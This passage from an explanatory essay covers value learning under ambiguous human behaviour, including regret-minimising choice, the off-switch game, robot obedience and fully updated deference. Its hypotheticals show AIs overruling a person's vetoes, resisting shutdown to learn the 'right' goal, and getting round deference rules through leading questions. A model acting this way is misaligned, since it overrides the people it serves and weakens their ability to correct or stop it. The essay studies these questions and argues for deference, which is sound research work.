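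The stakes are higher if AIs act on their conclusions. A related piece from Forethought, the research organization that published Bentham's Bulldog's essay, argues for handing major decisions to reflective AIs that revise their values through philosophy. Its reason is that locking in something close to current human values would probably lose almost all possible value. If that is right, refusing to let a capable AI improve on current premises is also very risky.

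### What each side would have to show

People who think greater capability won't help need more than the theorem to support their view. They need to find an important decision on which two accounts of a person recommend different actions, even though both accounts fit all the behavioral and brain data and hold up under careful argument. Whether an AI should make someone more rational without their consent may be such a decision. Those who doubt that capability helps would also have to show that very capable reasoners would still disagree about it after sharing everything they knew. Philosophers' current disagreement is only weak evidence of this, since they have had little time and few of the relevant facts.

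People who expect capable AI to choose premises well need to identify what would guide the choice, such as evidence that is more likely on one account than on the other, or an argument both sides would accept. They could start with mistakes that experimenters can verify, such as betting on heads because it is "due," and see whether an AI recognizes new kinds of mistakes that nobody has labeled for it. They could then check whether AIs that learned from different sources reach the same judgments about harder cases. Passing these tests would show capability in Carlsmith's sense. To show disposition as well, the AI would have to act on those judgments even when ignoring them would earn it a higher score.

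Those who think there is no fact about whether Maya's convenience counts would instead require that people endorse the AI's premises after thinking them over. But a persuasive AI could win that endorsement for almost any premise. Anyone using this standard would therefore have to show that people would have agreed without the AI's influence, which requires knowing which kinds of influence are acceptable.

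## Can an AI act well while several accounts of a person's values remain possible?

An AI that stocks Maya's kitchen has to act before everyone agrees on the right premises. It can act well without that agreement when one option is best on every account of her values that fits the evidence. For example, fresh cake is better than stale cake on all of those accounts. When no option is best on every account, the AI can look for one that can't turn out very badly, or let Maya overrule it.

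### Minimizing the worst-case loss

The test that Skalse and colleagues proposed classifies an ambiguity as either harmless or not. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much harm it could do. Their method needs evidence about the person and a description of the decision. Each demonstration or comparison excludes some reward functions, and the compatible set contains those that survive all the evidence. The decision consists of a list of options and a formula for the loss L(R, x) that option x would cause if R were the true reward function. The method chooses the option x that minimizes

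max L(R, x), over every R in the compatible set

If the true reward function is in the set, the actual loss can't exceed this maximum. Lazzati and Metelli call the maximum for the chosen option the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for that decision. If it is too large, developers have to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary compatible reward function and act as if it were true, without estimating how large the loss could be.

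Suppose the AI still thinks there is an 80% chance that Maya's pull toward the nearest plate is a value, and the caterer now offers a fruit tart as well. The AI has to choose one snack as a standing order, and the loss is regret:

| Snack | Value if the pull is a value (80%) | Value if it is a habit (20%) | Average value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.85 | −0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
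| Fruit tart | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fruit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

An AI that maximizes average value orders cake, and an AI that minimizes its largest regret orders the tart. The tart is worth 0.09 less on average, but its largest regret is less than half that of cake. That seems a good trade if nobody has much confidence in the 80%, which comes partly from starting beliefs that the AI can't check by watching Maya. If that probability were between about 14% and 69%, the tart would also have the highest average value. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume the learner has no probabilities for the reward functions.

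The cautious choice depends on what the AI measures. If it chose the row with the highest minimum value instead of minimizing regret, it would order fruit. But adding 1 to every number in the habit column, which doesn't change what Maya prefers, would switch that choice to the tart. Adding 1 wouldn't affect regret, because regret only compares options within the same account.

A worst-case rule also gives far-fetched accounts as much influence as plausible ones. Suppose someone adds an account in which cake and fruit are worth 0 and the tart is worth −2. The tart's largest regret rises to 2, so the AI switches to cake, however unlikely the new account is. Someone therefore has to decide which accounts to leave out.

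### When the set contains opposites

The tart is a good compromise because it is acceptable on both accounts. No option can be good on both if the set contains a reward function and its exact opposite, as it does when the AI can't rule out the sign-reversed twin. Suppose the AI considers only the table's first column of values and the same column with every sign reversed:

| Snack | Regret by the original values | Regret by the opposite values | Largest regret |
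|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fruit tart | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

The AI still orders the tart, but only because the tart's value is closest to the middle of the range. Anything that makes a snack better by one account makes it equally worse by the account's twin. Offered fresh cake, slightly stale cake and stale cake, this AI would choose the slightly stale cake. A cautious AI can therefore be useful only after someone has excluded the twin, and Armstrong and Mindermann draw the same lesson from their regret bound.

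### Declaring how imperfect people are

One way to exclude it is to assume a limit on how badly people do by their own values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to several imperfect people pursuing the same goal. For each person, the learner receives their behavior and a limit, ε, on how far that behavior falls short of the best possible. It keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. To give ε a fixed scale, the method requires rewards to be nonnegative and add up to 1.

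Suppose cake and fruit are the only options and Maya always takes cake. The number ε determines how strongly she could still prefer fruit. If ε is 0, cake must be at least as good for her as fruit. If ε is 0.4, fruit could be worth 0.7 and cake 0.3. If ε is 1, every reward function fits, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Several people with different weaknesses can reveal more than any one of them. Imagine two cooks who each spend half their time on soup and half on dessert. The first makes good soup but burns the dessert, and the second ruins the soup but makes good dessert. If good soup and good dessert are each worth 0.5 and everything else is worth nothing, both cooks fall short by 0.25. Under a reward function that values only burnt dessert, the first cook would be perfect but the second would fall short by 0.5. A declared limit of 0.25 on each cook's shortfall therefore rules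 out that reward function.

Kim and colleagues prove that, if the declared limits are correct, adding people never excludes the true reward function and never enlarges the set of candidates. They measure the remaining error by how far the truly best behavior could fall short according to any remaining candidate. This error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behavior and their limits are tight. It can also be small when nobody comes close, as long as every seriously wrong candidate is ruled out by at least one person's limit. They also construct cases where the first of these results makes the new method's error arbitrarily small, while two standard methods, one based on noisy rationality and the other on rankings, keep a fixed error.

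No set of limits rules out a reward function that values everything equally, so the learner needs further criteria to choose a useful one. Someone also has to set the limits. A company may know roughly how skilled its robot operators are, but nobody has measured how far Maya falls short of her own values. If the limit is set at 0.1 and her actual shortfall is 0.4, the method can exclude her true reward function, and a worst-case rule applied to the remaining functions then no longer protects her.

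### Letting the person overrule the AI

An AI could also leave part of the decision to Maya. Stuart Russell has proposed building AI systems around their uncertainty about what people want. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

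Such a machine may have a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when. An AI is considering an action worth U to a person, but doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either permits the action or switches the AI off. Let π(U) be the probability that the person permits an action worth U. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

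Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the AI's beliefs about U. If the person permits every good action and vetoes every bad one, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the caterer has no tarts today, and the AI is considering ordering cake instead of fruit. Suppose also that Maya knows whether her pull is a habit, and vetoes cake exactly when it is bad for her. At odds of 4 to 1, asking her then gains 0.13 per meal, which recovers the entire loss from not knowing her values.

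The gain shrinks or disappears if her vetoes are less reliable:

| What happens | Average value at odds of 4 to 1 | Average value at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI orders cake without asking | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| It asks, and her vetoes are always right | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| It asks, and her vetoes are noisily rational with β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| It asks, and she decides by coin toss | 0.28 | 0.05 |
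| It asks, and her vetoes are always wrong | −0.13 | −0.33 |

With β = 1, her vetoes are as noisy as the cake-lover's snack choices. A fairly confident AI should then order without asking, while an AI with even odds should ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't. In the models of both Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Benavoli and colleagues, an AI that is certain of a person's values has no reason to defer to that person if they make mistakes.

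*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for an AI that learns from preferences the person communicates. But developers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain AI would ask so often that it would be of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty hurt its performance more when it had more actions to choose from.

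The function π describes how Maya's values lead to her vetoes, so it is a planner. The AI has to assume that her vetoes reflect her values. Vetoes are behavior too, so collecting more of them can't confirm that assumption.

Still, the AI needs to assume much less than a full theory of Maya's mistakes. If her vetoes are equally reliable under both accounts, asking her is worthwhile when she is right more than 57% of the time at even odds, or more than 84% of the time at odds of 4 to 1.

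### When vetoes are biased

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers a person's values from their orders and can disobey. They prove that always obeying is best only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better by acting on its own estimate of their values. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. In simulations, the robot eventually gained more from disobeying people who made more mistakes, but it also took longer to learn their values.

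Disobedience can do harm if the AI's model of the person is wrong. Suppose the AI believes that Maya feels guilty about cake, so she vetoes it 50% of the time when she would be better off with it and 90% of the time when she wouldn't. The AI starts with odds of 4 to 1 that cake is better for her, asks whether to order it, and she says no. The chance that cake is better for her falls from 80% to 69%, and the average value of cake falls to 0.38, which is still above zero, so the AI orders it anyway. If the AI is wrong about the guilt and her vetoes are accurate, it has overruled a correct refusal. Further refusals won't change its mind if it attributes all of them to the same guilt.

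Some errors in the model are less serious. Milli and colleagues consider a robot that acts on whichever values make the person's past orders most likely. If it assumes noisy rationality but is wrong about the amount of noise, it scales all its estimates by the same factor, so its choices don't change. Leaving out something the person cares about is worse, because the robot then disobeys too often and blind obedience may give better results. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than necessary but still learns the right values eventually.

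They also propose a test for missing features. After seeing only one order, this robot should nearly always agree with it, because almost any order is the best one under some set of values. The robot obeys the first several orders and checks whether it would have agreed with each one if it had seen no others. If it would often have disagreed, its model probably leaves something out, and it should keep obeying. The test could reveal that an AI had never considered convenience, but it wouldn't reveal Maya's guilt, because a steady bias against cake looks the same as a dislike of cake. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

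### When the AI can already predict the answer

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources of information might disable its switch, gather that information and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, developed this into a broader objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out.

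Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is right, and no outcome is nearly ideal for all three. It starts pursuing the first goal, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the first goal is wrong. If it compromises between the other two, it might achieve 50% of what is possible. If it shuts down, the programmers, who know the right goal, might achieve 70%. But if it resists and studies the programmers until it knows which goal is right, it could achieve nearly 100%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist from the start.

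Developers could try to make the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by observing people. But it was willing to shut down only because it thought people's behavior was a good guide to that goal. If no observation can resolve the remaining uncertainty, the AI will average over it and maximize

Σ P(i) × Uᵢ

where P(i) is its final probability that goal i is the right one and Uᵢ is how well an outcome achieves that goal. From then on, it acts as if it had always had this fixed goal.

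The ambiguity about Maya's pull works the same way if the AI can predict everything she would say about it and both accounts predict the same answers. Asking her would leave the odds at 4 to 1, so the AI has no informational reason to consult her, even though it still doesn't know what she values. If she would veto cake 30% of the time on either account, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.55, or about 0.39, less than the 0.55 from ordering without asking.

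Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. People argue that it should shut down because it doesn't know the color. It asks them, learns that it's red, and goes ahead with red paperclips.

Defenders of Russell's approach reply that an AI that initially gave the true values some probability would resist only when it could really do better than people. This reply is good when evidence can eventually single out the true values, but much weaker when several accounts fit all the evidence, because the evidence then never makes the true account more probable relative to the others.

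The same essay reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. He also argued that a method for learning values is progress, much as an algorithm for square roots improves on guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct method would almost certainly be much simpler than a full description of human values. But he replied that if the method learns the wrong values, having learned them from people won't make the AI any easier to shut down.

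Yudkowsky seems right about this, although a small error need not lead to conflict. The essay applies the argument even to an AI whose goal is 0.1% off. But Arbital says such an AI might not resist if its goal and people's goal have the same best outcome, or if it would lose more by fighting people than it would gain from the outcome it prefers.

### Reasons to defer that don't depend on information

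People ask each other's permission for reasons besides learning the answer. A surgeon who is certain that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask, because the decision belongs to the patient. If Maya has the same kind of authority over what she eats, the AI should accept her refusal even if it predicted the refusal and considers it a mistake.

Developers could directly require the AI never to go ahead after a refusal, even when it calculates that going ahead would be better. In the example of Maya's guilt, the AI estimates that obeying her vetoes is worth 0.33 per meal and ignoring them is worth 0.55. If the AI is wrong about the guilt and her vetoes are accurate, obeying them is worth 0.68, and the requirement protects her even if nobody discovers the mistake.

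Respecting her authority is also a normative premise, but it is easier to state than a theory of her errors and doesn't require anyone to decide whether her pull is a habit. Developers would still have to decide who has authority over what. The toddler shouldn't be able to stop the car, and Maya may refuse the cake in the afternoon after ordering it that morning. Developers would also have to prevent the AI from getting around the requirement, for example by wording the question so that she agrees or by acting before she notices.

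Earlier attempts to make an AI willing to shut down show how difficult the engineering is. Soares and co-authors tried to modify an AI's goal so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best made the AI indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Arbital suggests looking for an AI that believes its own reasoning about values will be wrong even after considering all the evidence. Nobody knows how to build one, because an AI that learns of a flaw in its reasoning would normally correct for it and then trust the result.

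Russell's recent remarks also support not relying on an AI to know exactly what people want. In October 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that in the same interview he called perfectly aligned machines an unattainable goal.

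According to InternetUA, Russell's reason was that it is hard to specify a powerful system's goal correctly in advance. He compared this difficulty to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. It differs from the problem that behavior is ambiguous, and Russell isn't reported as saying whether an AI that has finished learning would still defer. He called for governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft. Regulators could withhold a certificate even if the AI saw no reason to defer to them.
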